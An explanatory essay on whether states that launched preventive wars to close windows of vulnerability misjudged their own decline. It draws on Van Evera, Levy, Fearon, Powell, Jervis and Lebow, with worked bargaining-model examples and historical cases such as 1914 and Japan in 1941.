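# Had states that fought to close windows of vulnerability misjudged their own decline?

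## What is a window of vulnerability, and why would a state fight to close one?

A window of vulnerability is a period when a state expects its strength to fall so far behind a rival's that the rival could attack or coerce it. Governments that saw such a period coming have sometimes started a war before it arrived, which is called a preventive war. The Athenian historian Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War of 431–404 BC to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys, from Frederick the Great's attack on Austria in 1740 to the American-led war against Iraq in 1991.

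Scholars disagree about whether those governments had judged their own prospects correctly. Van Evera and Richard Ned Lebow think many of the windows were illusory or too small to exploit, while Dale Copeland thinks the leaders of declining powers mostly saw real shifts. Even when a forecast of decline is correct, it is unclear why it should lead to war, since wars are destructive and expensive, and a rising rival usually does not want to fight while it is still the weaker side.

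### Kinds of window

Decline in this literature means relative decline. A state can grow richer and better armed every year and still decline if its rival grows faster.

The word "window" entered strategic debate in the 1970s. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can still gain by force what it expects to be unable to gain later. Van Evera describes it as a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability as a growing weakness in defence. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both, but one that expects to fall from superiority to equality faces only the loss of an opportunity, which is a much weaker reason to fight. Van Evera thinks this partly explains why American officials took more risks in 1952–54, when they saw their military lead over the Soviet Union fading, but did not start a war.

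Windows also differ in length. Long-term windows come from slow trends in economic growth or arms, and short-term ones come from sudden moves such as calling up reserves. German planners saw both kinds in 1914. Russia had planned a military build-up for the years to 1917, so they were looking about three years ahead. Once mobilisation began, a further window of a few weeks opened, because the German army could be ready a month before the Russian army.

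Windows can open because of changes in states' armies or economies, or because of changes in diplomatic alignments. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 partly because Napoleon was keeping British forces busy in Europe, and Turkey attacked Russia in 1853 partly because it had British and French backing that it did not expect to keep. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 involved both kinds of change. A Czech arms deal the year before was expected to make Egypt much stronger, and Britain and France were temporarily willing to fight on Israel's side. Diplomatic windows are harder to check afterwards because counting divisions or factories won't reveal them.

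### Prevention and pre-emption

People often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, and governments have reasons to encourage the confusion, since pre-emption sounds closer to self-defence. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent and that it will do better by striking first. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since no Iraqi attack was imminent and the aim was to stop a future shift in power.

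The standard account of the preventive motivation for war is Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). Leaders have this motivation when they perceive that their military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. A shift in power leads to preventive war through this motivation, so leaders must first notice the shift, and even an imagined one can motivate them strongly. Levy argues that the strength of the motivation depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' appetite for risk, domestic politics and the military's influence can also strengthen or weaken the motivation.

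Levy has good reason to speak of a preventive motivation rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes. In the later essay *Preventive War*, he writes that he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself to cause a war. Evidence that a cabinet feared decline is therefore not enough to show that the fear caused the war.

Van Evera separates prevention from pre-emption by asking which side gains from acting quickly. Pre-emption arises from an advantage in moving first, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Prevention arises from a shift in power, which gives only the declining side a reason to hurry, while the rising side has a reason to wait. This is a useful first test, but Levy rejects both parts of it. Pre-emption can be one-sided: in 1973 Israel, as the stronger party, had an incentive to let its enemies strike first. Both sides can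 also have preventive motives, as before the war of 1870, when France feared a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms.

In the second case, each rival fears it is losing ground to the other, but they cannot both be right if they use the same measure. Levy suggests that at least one has misread the balance or the trend, or that they are measuring different things, as when one side thinks of its region and the other of the world. Mutual preventive fear is therefore a sign of possible error, but it does not show who is wrong.

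In real crises, prevention and pre-emption overlap. Van Evera counts the 1967 war as both, since Israel feared an imminent attack and also faced Arab armies that were growing daily on its borders. Levy notes that the two are especially hard to separate when a window opens because a hostile coalition is forming, since the more certain the coalition is, the sooner war seems likely and the more the situation resembles pre-emption.

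### The commitment problem

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that expecting to be weaker later is not enough to explain why a state would fight now. War destroys things, so there is always some division of whatever is in dispute that would leave both sides better off than fighting. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so we still need to explain why it does not offer the declining state a good enough deal.

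Fearon argues that the rising state cannot bind itself to honour the deal after it has grown stronger, because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. This is known as a commitment problem.

Two states dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7. The winner would hold the prize in both years, and the war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state and 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to its rival.

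A peaceful bargain could leave both states better off than war. If the declining state took 0.7 of the prize each year, it would have 1.4 and the rival 0.6. But suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.3 by next year. A war fought then, over the one remaining year, would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, so the rival will offer 0.2 instead of the promised 0.7, and the declining state will have to accept. The declining state foresees this and disregards the promise. The most the rival can give it today is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. With the 0.2 for next year, peace is worth at most 1.2. War now is worth 1.3, so the declining state fights.

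If only the forecast changes, and the chance of winning next year will really be 0.5, the declining state can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 next year, and peace can be worth as much as 1.4.

| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |

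If *p* is the state's chance of winning now and *q* its chance next year, it fights when 2*p* − 0.1 > 1 + *q* − 0.1, which simplifies to 2*p* > 1 + *q*. The cost of war drops out because the declining state loses 0.1 either way. It bears that cost directly if it fights now, and if it waits, the rival can offer it 0.1 less next year than the odds alone would justify.

A government that expects 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 will thus start a war it should have avoided, even if it is right about today's balance, the losses from fighting and what its rival wants. A government that makes the opposite error, expecting 0.5 when the truth is 0.3, will keep a peace it later regrets.

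In Fearon's model, neither state makes such an error. Both agree about present and future power and fully understand each other's motives, yet they can still go to war, so a preventive war need not be a blunder. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

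The arithmetic depends partly on who makes the offers. The example follows Fearon in letting the rising state make them, so that state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make them. In the example, the rival would then settle next year for 0.6, which is its 0.7 chance of victory less the cost of war. The declining state would keep 0.4, and peace could be worth 1.4 to it even after its chance of victory fell to 0.3. It would fight only if it expected that chance to fall below 0.2.

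The number of years at stake also matters. If there is a third year, and the chance of winning falls to 0.5 and stays there, war now is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0 and peace is worth at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9. The fall to 0.5 that did not justify war over two years therefore does justify it over three. A state has to forecast how long its decline will last as well as how deep it will be, and Levy accordingly expects permanent shifts to provoke force more often than temporary ones.

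Fearon's version has no last year. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the *rising* state's chances of victory now and later, *c* the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. The declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a patient state would fight over almost any lasting decline. That seems too strong to describe real states, and it follows from treating war as a one-time cost weighed against an endless stream of benefits. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. Patient states then fight when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is larger than *d*. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, that chance has to shift by more than about 11 percentage points.

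Powell's general rule for these cases is that bargaining fails when the power that shifts from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. Speed matters because the rising state can never concede more than everything at stake today. It can compensate its rival for a slow decline through a series of concessions, but a sudden decline would require a larger concession than it can make.

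States can try to avoid such a war. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, and Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", under which a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, as an example of this. A declining state would also be safer if it could commit itself to fight next year rather than yield, since it would then keep its bargaining power, but that promise is as hard to believe as its rival's. Some concessions make the problem worse by strengthening the state that receives them. Finland refused to cede a few islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it thought he would use the stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

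The theory explains wars started by rising states poorly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state never starts a war, because it gains by waiting. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway.

### The offence-defence balance

The example took the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 as given. In practice a government has only cruder measures, such as a rival's divisions, ships or steel output, and must estimate how a change in them would affect its chances in a war. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much stronger an attacker must be than a defender to conquer. According to Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the balance depends on technology, but also on geography, military doctrine, the structure of societies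 and the readiness of other states to help a victim.

Suppose a state has twice its rival's forces, but the rival will soon have twice the state's. If a 2:1 advantage is enough for conquest, the declining state can conquer its rival now but will soon be open to conquest itself. If conquest takes 3:1, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift, so in Van Evera's terms there is no window, even though the ratio of forces changes fourfold.

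A state can therefore forecast its rival's growth correctly and still overestimate the danger, if it thinks conquest is easier than it is. The same mistake makes fighting now look more attractive, because the state will also overestimate its own chances of a quick victory.

How far the offense-defense balance explains the frequency of war is less certain. Fearon has argued that easy conquest could make states more cautious, since a war they lose might then destroy them. Van Evera grants that the logic seems sound but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. When Fearon checked the theory against European wars, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), he judged the support for it "decidedly mixed". The evidence in its favour was that the major powers have been at peace with one another in the nuclear age and that states with a common border have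 fought far more often than states without one. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, which weakens the second piece of evidence.

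## What would count as having misjudged decline?

A government that starts a preventive war has to believe five separate things, and it can be right about some and wrong about others. It must believe that a rival is growing faster, that the rival will use its new strength to attack or coerce it, and that it cannot change the trend by changing its own conduct. It must also believe that no ally, arms programme or settlement would keep it safe, and that war would stop its decline with losses it can bear.

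Van Evera writes that the windows behind many preventive wars were "nonexistent or too small to exploit with success", which covers at least two different mistakes. A government that sees a nonexistent window has misjudged the trend or the danger in it, while one that attacks when the window is too small may have forecast the trend correctly but misjudged what war could achieve.

### The five judgements

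A forecast of decline needs a measure and a date before anyone can check it. Levy points out that governments threatened by the same rival can fear different things, as in the mid-1930s, when France worried most about the German army and Britain about German air power. Levy also suggests that leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise go by how fast it is rising. Speed is a poor guide when the rival is recovering from a defeat, because such growth often slows once the recovery is complete.

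Leaders may also misjudge how fast their state is declining. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins argue in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior* that leaders adjust their estimate of a rival's power too little as new information comes in, then revise it all at once after a shock such as a war. They converted statistics on the European powers into scores that moved in this way, and these scores matched what German leaders wrote in diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914 better than the raw statistics did. If they are right, a government that has ignored a rival's steady growth for years may come to believe that it faces a sudden jump in the rival's power, the kind of shift that makes bargaining hardest.

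Leaders must also judge what the rival would do with its strength. In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Leaders tend to assume that everyone can see their peaceful intentions, so they interpret another state's precautions as aggression. They also notice crises and new weapons more than quiet cooperation. If the danger is coercion rather than attack, the size of the likely concessions matters, because giving up a border town might do far less harm than a war.

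Governments easily overlook how their own policies contribute to their decline. Jervis cites Richard Perle, an American defence official, who argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the arms would be needed, and if it was not, only money would be lost. Perle left out the possibility that a peaceful rival would become frightened and arm in response. A decline that a state has caused itself is still real, but the state may be able to stop it by reversing its policy, unless the rival no longer trusts it. The test is whether a change of policy would still have slowed the rival when the government chose war.

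A state could also find allies, arm, revive its economy or reach a settlement. These alternatives only have to leave it better off than a war would, even if they don't preserve its present position. Jervis thinks leading powers often underestimate how strongly other states will resist a country that is growing dominant, which would make them give up on allies too soon. Levy adds that a fast shift in power leaves less time for any of these remedies, so a government may correctly judge that they exist but would come too late.

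The remaining question is what war would achieve. Winning battles is not enough if, as Levy notes, the rival can rebuild within a few years. Governments and the public do not always consider this. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes how Hillary Clinton promised to use force as president if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon, and criticizes the lack of debate afterward over whether an attack would solve the problem.

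These judgements are logically separate, but errors in them may occur together. Jervis suggests that leaders who expect to grow weaker and see no diplomatic way out may exaggerate their chances of winning now, because otherwise they would have to admit that they have no solution.

### A government that is right only about the trend

Suppose a state called Norland has 50 divisions and its neighbour Sudland has 40. Norland's general staff predicts that in five years Norland will have 60 and Sudland 80. Norland attacks to prevent this.

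| Judgement | What Norland's government believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Without war, Sudland will have 80 divisions to Norland's 60 | It would |
| Consequences | Sudland will then invade, or demand Norland's coastal provinces | Sudland wants the divisions to defend its own ports, and conquering Norland would take an advantage of three to one |
| Cause | Sudland is arming because it is ambitious | Sudland is arming because Norland seized one of its ports, and would stop if Norland gave the port back |
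| Alternatives | Nobody will help Norland | A third state with 30 divisions would sign a defensive alliance |
| Result of war | Norland will win within months and be safe for a generation | The war lasts three years, costs Norland half its army, and Sudland rebuilds within five |

Norland's government forecast its decline correctly but adopted a bad policy. A historian could confirm the forecast by checking the number of divisions, but one who looked only at the war might conclude that the government had imagined the whole danger.

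Correcting any one of several beliefs would have been enough to keep Norland at peace. For instance, with the alliance it could have set 90 divisions against Sudland's 80, even if it had been right about Sudland's ambitions. But waiting would have depended on beliefs about the same five things, and those could have been wrong too. As Levy says, inaction in the face of decline is also a gamble. If Sudland had really wanted the coastal provinces and the third state had backed out, waiting would have been a mistake.

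### Why victory and defeat prove little

Jervis argues that a lost war does not prove the attacker misjudged its decline. A state may think its chances of winning are poor and still have good reason to fight, if victory would bring large gains and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed to keep the peace.

The version of Fearon's model with one offer a year gives the same result. Suppose the prize is at stake for five years, and the declining state's chance of winning is 0.4 now and will be 0.1 from next year on. For that state, war now is worth 5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9, and peace is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. It therefore does better to fight, even though it will probably lose. In ten such wars, a historian could expect to find about six defeats even if no state had misjudged anything.

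A state's defeat is better evidence that it misjudged the war than that it misjudged its decline. A cabinet that expected to win in weeks and was still at war years later was probably wrong about what war would achieve, but its forecast of the rival's growth may still have been sound. The rival's strength late in the war doesn't settle the question either, because a country fighting for survival usually arms much faster than it would have in peacetime.

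Victory proves only that the attacker was strong enough at the time, so it can't confirm that the attacker would have been weaker later. In fact, a state is especially likely to win if it attacks a rival that was never going to catch up. Victory can also make a decision look less uncertain than it was. Jervis notes that before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan won, but those estimates would have been just as reasonable if it had lost.

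### Reasonable forecasts and correct forecasts

Jervis distinguishes between whether a perception turned out to be true and whether it was a reasonable inference from the information leaders had. The two often differ, because analysts can be right or wrong however carefully they reason. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better or had more evidence than those who disagreed.

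Forecasts of decline are also matters of probability. In the two-year example, the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today and should fight if it expects that chance to fall below 0.4. Suppose its advisers see a 60 per cent probability that the chance will fall to 0.2 and a 40 per cent probability that it will fall only to 0.5. The average is 0.32, so the government fights. If the chance would really have fallen only to 0.5, peace would have been the better choice, even though the government reasoned correctly and its probabilities may have been exactly right.

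No single case can refute a probabilistic forecast of decline. As Jervis says, someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance is not proved wrong when it fails to happen once. Checking the odds would require many similar forecasts, but governments seldom face the same shift in power twice.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge leaders fairly, because warnings are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. The case against a government is stronger if it never considered a milder forecast of decline, or dismissed one because it was inconvenient. Whether the window was real is therefore a separate question from whether the leaders blundered.

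### Hindsight, pretext and selection

The greatest difficulty is that a preventive war keeps anyone from observing the future the attacker feared. If Norland attacks, nobody will ever see Sudland with 80 divisions at peace. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Department of Defense, concludes that doubters will always question such wars, because heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed. Without that evidence, the attacker cannot prove its case and critics will find it hard to disprove. Jervis goes further, arguing that only war can establish the true military balance and that a state's intentions may remain unclear even after historians have read all its records.

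Leaders also have reasons to misstate their motives. A government that wants territory, or a popular victory at home, can present its war as a response to a growing danger. If it never believed it was declining, it did not misjudge its decline, and its war should not count as evidence that states see illusory windows. Leaders can also hide a preventive motive. Levy notes that they sometimes try to provoke the rival into starting the war, so that they can blame it and win support at home and abroad. Other leaders may sincerely believe their state was declining without having gone to war for that reason, because, as Jervis warns, people can form beliefs to fit what they have already done.

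The choice of cases can also mislead. Scholars study war more than peace, and Jervis concedes that little is known about how accurately states at peace perceive one another. He suspects that peace owes more to routine and constraint than to accurate perception. Van Evera openly disregards the usual rule that a theory of war must also be tested on cases of peace, although one of his three case studies of windows, American policy in 1950–54, did not end in war.

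Governments that exaggerate their decline are more likely to fight. Suppose that thirty states each have a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, and that this chance will fall to 0.5 for all of them. Ten expect it to fall to 0.3, ten to 0.5, and ten expect no fall. The thirty forecasts are right on average, but only the ten most pessimistic states go to war. Anyone who studied only those wars would find a misjudgement in every case, and might wrongly conclude that governments in general exaggerate their decline. The errors would still weaken the case for those ten wars.

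### Which evidence helps

The most useful estimates are those that officials wrote for one another before the government had decided on war. They are less likely than speeches to contain arguments meant for the public, though they are not neutral, since an army that wants more money has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. An estimate is more credible if a finance or foreign ministry with different interests reached the same figure. Historians can also check forecasts about the years before the war. If a general staff predicted how many divisions the rival would have in three years, historians can compare the prediction with the actual number and see whether the staff's errors ran in one direction.

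The rising state's budgets, building schedules and war plans are better evidence of where it was heading. Levy complains that most studies of preventive war neglect the rising state's side. Its records can change the assessment considerably. Jervis cites the historian Robert Seton-Watson, who thought that Disraeli's cabinet in the 1870s greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and that even its most anti-Russian members would have been reassured had they read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But plans can fall behind schedule, and a rising state's leaders may not know what they will want once they are stronger. Their files are therefore more useful for checking the trend than its consequences.

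Dissenting forecasts help show whether a belief was reasonable. If an official argued at the time, with reasons others could have checked, that the rival's growth would slow or that an ally was available, the government had access to a different view. A dissenter who merely guessed right is weaker evidence, as Vansittart's case suggests.

Finally, historians can look at declining states that kept the peace and see what the stronger rival actually did. These states may have stayed at peace because their rivals were friendlier or their decline milder than those of states that fought, so the comparison needs care. The most informative cases are those in which a government received a forecast as gloomy as the ones that led others to fight, seriously considered war and decided against it.

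## What did Van Evera and Lebow argue, and how strong is their evidence?

Van Evera argues that a government that thinks it is declining behaves more dangerously, whether or not it is right, and that such governments are usually wrong about that. He supports the first claim with three case studies, but his evidence for the second is mainly a single paragraph at the end of the same chapter.

### How windows make war more likely

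A rising state could make concessions to gain time, but Van Evera argues that this often fails because windows damage the diplomacy it requires.

The commitment problem causes part of the damage. In the 1930s, Arab leaders doubted the value of an agreement with the Zionists because they expected the Zionists to break it once the Jewish population of Palestine had grown.

Haste also cuts diplomacy short. In 1755 Britain and France were negotiating over the Ohio Valley, in a dispute that had grown largely out of false intelligence. French leaders were just finding this out when, fearing war, they rushed troops to North America in warships stripped of their guns. Britain took the chance to attack an unarmed fleet, and the talks collapsed. In 1812 the United States went to war only weeks before it would have learned that Britain was giving in to its main demand.

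The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how extra time can help policymakers find alternatives to an attack. For the first three days most American policymakers favoured an air attack on the Soviet missiles. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day, and took another week to see that a pledge not to invade Cuba might settle the crisis, as it eventually did.

Rising states also have a reason to hide their grievances until they are strong enough to press them. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in 1940 that Germany had survived its weak years by keeping its opponents unsure of its aims. Concealment can prevent an early attack, but other states may then organise their defence too late, and nobody corrects any mistaken beliefs behind the grievances.

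Even a declining state that does not want war may take greater risks, because war now looks less bad than war later. Van Evera describes how hawks in Germany in 1914 and in Japan in 1941 argued that a crisis would test the rival's intentions. If the rival fought, they reasoned, it would have fought later anyway, so nothing would be lost. But the provocation itself may make the rival hostile and lead it to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

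The rising state may learn that its rival is considering a preventive war and decide to move first. A Russian general later explained his country's mobilisation in 1914 partly by saying that Russia's leaders believed Germany wanted to fight before the Russian arms programme was complete. Even a window that the declining state has imagined can therefore make war more likely, because of how the other side reacts.

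Van Evera accepts that windows sometimes help keep the peace. A rising state may postpone a quarrel so long that it fades, and a declining state may settle while it still has something to bargain with. He thinks these cases are far less common than the dangerous ones, but he doesn't count cases of either kind.

### What the case studies tested

The most direct test would compare many states and periods to see whether those with larger windows fought more wars. Van Evera proposes this test but does not carry it out, because measuring windows across history would take an enormous amount of data. Instead, he derives four predictions from his theory about how governments that saw windows should behave, and checks them against Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54.

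| Prediction | Japan | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that see large shifts in power act more dangerously than other states | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The same state's behaviour changes as its window opens or closes | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Leaders give the shift in power as their reason | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Officials who see a larger window want a tougher policy | No result given | No result given | Supported |

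Van Evera chose these cases because the records are good and leaders' beliefs about the size of their windows changed sharply over time. He also thinks rival theories do not easily explain some of the results. For example, it is hard to see why Japan would attack a country with ten times its industrial power unless Japan's leaders thought they had a brief advantage and faced ruin if they waited.

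Van Evera uses the German case to compare his theory with another explanation, Hitler's ideology. Hitler's writings pointed towards conquest in the east, yet Germany fought France and Britain before it attacked the Soviet Union. Van Evera argues that windows explain this order better than ideology does. He seems right about the order, but Hitler said in 1939 that everything he did was directed against Russia, and that he would defeat the West first if he had to. Hitler may have gone to war because of his ideology and chosen when to attack each country because of windows.

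Hitler's statements are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Van Evera writes that Hitler relied on window arguments to win over doubtful generals, some of whom had plotted to prevent war the year before. Hitler's speeches therefore show which arguments he expected to persuade them, but may show less about his own motives.

The American case is more informative, even though the United States did not start a preventive war. In 1950, officials inside the government thought the country was weak but getting stronger and advised caution, while commentators outside it thought the country was already strong and wanted a more aggressive policy. Both groups were looking at the same rival at the same time, so different circumstances cannot explain their disagreement. Some of the commentators may have thought the country was strong because they already wanted to confront the Soviet Union.

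Van Evera counts the absence of war in that case as a failed prediction. American leaders expected to fall only to equality with the Soviet Union, and they thought a preventive war would be very costly. He is more lenient about Britain and France, which were militarily superior to Germany in 1933–35 but did not even consider attacking. He says this weakens his theory only a little, because they underestimated German aggressiveness and so did not expect a later war. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because if a state with a real window does nothing, a defender of the theory can usually say that the state's leaders did not see the window or did not fear what would follow.

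The case studies provide good evidence that leaders who think power is shifting against them become more willing to take risks and less patient with diplomacy. They provide weaker evidence that this makes war more frequent, since Van Evera never compared how often war occurs with and without this belief. They were not designed to show how often leaders are wrong about the shift.

### How many of the windows were false?

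Van Evera writes that windows have been "far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality". He repeats the point in a 2018 teaching outline, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, calling windows "common in perception, rare in reality". In the book he supports it with a list of wars, which he sorts roughly as follows.

| Van Evera's verdict | Windows |
|---|---|
| The window was unreal | Germany 1914 |
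| The window was not large enough to reward the use of force | France 1792 and 1870, the United States 1812, the Confederacy 1861, Germany 1939, 1940 and 1941, Japan 1941, Israel 1956 |
| Preventive war succeeded | Japan 1904, Israel 1967, the United States 1991 |

He plainly calls only one of the thirteen windows unreal. He describes Japan's window in 1941 as large, though not large enough, and says "the same was true" of eight others. A footnote adds that Israel's window in 1956 was mostly an illusion, which makes two. For the remaining eight, he appears to accept that some kind of window existed and to criticise the decision to fight. That criticism does not show that these governments were wrong about the trend.

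Van Evera does have a reason for combining the two errors. In his theory, a shift in power matters only if it changes who can conquer whom. If a state attacks at its strongest moment and still cannot conquer its rival, conquest must be difficult, and the rival might have found it just as difficult a few years later. This argument works best when the two sides are similar in size and geography. It works badly for Japan in 1941, because Japan's inability to defeat the United States is almost no evidence about whether the United States could defeat Japan. The argument also leaves out coercion, since a state can lose a great deal in negotiations without being conquered.

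Some of the wars on the list have little to do with decline. The United States attacked in 1812 because Napoleon was keeping Britain busy, not because it expected to become weaker than Britain in the long run. If that war failed, it shows that the Americans overestimated an opportunity, but it is not evidence about whether states that fear for their future are right to do so.

The list of successes is also incomplete. Earlier in the same chapter, Van Evera says that Bismarck was drawn to war with Austria in 1866 partly because Austria had not finished reforming its army and no other power was likely to interfere. He also says that Prussia's chief of staff wanted war with France in 1870 before French army reforms took effect. Prussia won both wars quickly, yet only France's window of 1870 appears in the final count. Frederick the Great's attack on Austria in 1740, which also exploited a temporary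 weakness, won Prussia the rich province of Silesia. Adding these three wars would raise the number of successes from three to six, against ten failures.

That would still leave more failures than successes, so the warning against preventive war holds. But neither total measures how often leaders misjudged their decline, because the outcome of a war doesn't show whether the forecast behind it was sound.

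Van Evera also lists about ten wars that might not have broken out without real or perceived windows. This list has a similar problem. In several of the wars, the window mattered because it rushed the diplomacy. After the landing at Inchon in September 1950 broke the North Korean army, American leaders had little time to destroy it before it regrouped. They decided within twelve days to cross into North Korea, before China could make its warnings clear. The window was real, but they underestimated China. Similarly, the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939 before the Finns had understood that refusing its demands meant war.

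### Lebow's doubts

In *Between Peace and War* (1981), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that fear of approaching decline was a major motive for several of the governments that started brinkmanship crises, in which a state challenges a rival and expects it to back down. This fits Van Evera's claim that declining states take bigger risks. In 1984 Lebow published a more sceptical article, *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*, which Van Evera cites as an expression of doubt about how dangerous windows are.

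The article is mainly about states that had a military advantage over a rival, and less about states that feared the balance would soon turn against them. Its scepticism therefore applies less to the second group, because a state that passes up an opportunity might still fight to avoid being at a rival's mercy later. Military Strategy Magazine notes more broadly that most states facing a rising power have responded by strengthening their own defences.

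Lebow later examined power transition theory, a rival theory about shifts in power. It began with the political scientist A. F. K. Organski and holds that major war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. Organski and Jacek Kugler suggested that the rising state is more likely to start the war, whereas a theory of preventive war would predict that the declining state is. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found little support for power transition theory's main claims. Power transitions were very rare and seldom resulted from one economy growing faster than another. Most happened peacefully, and they were more often the result of a war than the cause of one.

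These findings cast doubt on several beliefs behind preventive war. If rivals seldom overtake each other through economic growth, a government that expects to be overtaken this way should be cautious about its forecast. If most transitions are peaceful, being overtaken is less dangerous than many leaders have thought. Lebow and Valentino also found that war rarely settles the conflicts of interest that a transition creates, so even the winner may face the same dispute again.

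However, a state can have a reason for preventive war even if it won't be overtaken. In the three-year version of Fearon's example, the declining state fights because its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which leaves it equal to its rival. A study that counts only completed transitions would miss that case, as well as any transition that a preventive war had stopped. The record of peaceful transitions may also partly reflect which states were involved, since a country has less reason to fight a rival it trusts.

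In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow goes further and questions whether fear for security causes many of these wars. Using data on wars since 1648, he finds that rising, great and dominant powers rarely fought mainly for security or material interests. They fought far more often for standing, meaning their rank and reputation among other states.

This is hard to reconcile with Van Evera, who finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys. Both could be right if fear of decline was often present but seldom the main motive. Fear of decline is also difficult to separate from concern for rank. When General Tojo, Japan's prime minister, warned in November 1941 that waiting would make Japan "a third-class nation", he was talking about losing rank as well as oil and ships. Researchers who assign each war a principal motive have to count a statement like that as evidence of one or the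 other.

Van Evera hopes to prevent wars by correcting leaders' false beliefs about power. If Lebow is right that leaders mostly fought for standing, correcting those beliefs would have prevented fewer wars than Van Evera thinks, because some of the leaders who talked about decline would have found another reason to fight.

### Why might leaders see false windows?

Van Evera ends his chapter by calling the source of false windows "an important puzzle". Nearly twenty years later, he was still asking his students why leaders so often imagine windows that do not exist. Psychologists and scholars of military organisations have offered partial answers.

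Lebow prefers to explain these errors by motivated bias, an idea he developed alongside Robert Jervis and Janice Gross Stein. Leaders who badly need a policy to work, perhaps because their position at home depends on it, come to believe whatever makes that policy look sensible. A cabinet already leaning towards war would find reasons to think that its rival was about to become unbeatable and that victory was still possible. If this explanation is correct, the errors should mostly appear after leaders have a reason to want war, and they should tend to make the case for fighting look stronger than it is.

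Van Evera notes that in 1941 Japan's top policy group never seriously discussed the chances of winning a war against the United States and Britain, and that the army chief of staff objected to spending even four or five more days on study. The records of the meetings fit two explanations. The leaders may not have wanted to hear the answer, or they may have thought they were running out of time, which is Van Evera's own explanation.

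American officials in 1950 are harder to explain this way. General Omar Bradley thought the United States might be in danger of losing a world war fought that November. Van Evera considers this fear exaggerated, because the United States had far more industry than the Soviet Union and nearly all the world's atomic weapons. These officials wanted to avoid war until the country had rearmed, so their pessimism cannot have come from a wish to justify an attack. It may have come from a wish for a larger military budget. That would still be a motivated error, but one that led to caution.

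Other biases do not depend on motives. *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera's course notes on misperception, draws on Jervis's early work to argue that states credit their own policies when a rival behaves well and blame the rival's character when it behaves badly. They therefore underestimate how much they have provoked the rival and conclude that its hostility is permanent. This would make a rising rival look more dangerous than it is, but it would not make the rival appear to grow faster. The bias is also too general to explain much alone, because if every state has it, something else must explain why only some go to war.

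Van Evera also blames military organisations. Armed forces need a lot of money and many conscripts, and they have to justify these demands. They usually know more about foreign armies than anyone else in the government, and they have great prestige, so civilians find it hard to contradict them. Some have taught civilians that rivals are hostile, conquest is easy, and windows are common and large. For the last belief, he cites the German and Austrian armies in 1914, the French and Prussian armies in 1867, the British navy in 1898, which wanted to attack a rising France, and two American generals of the 1950s.

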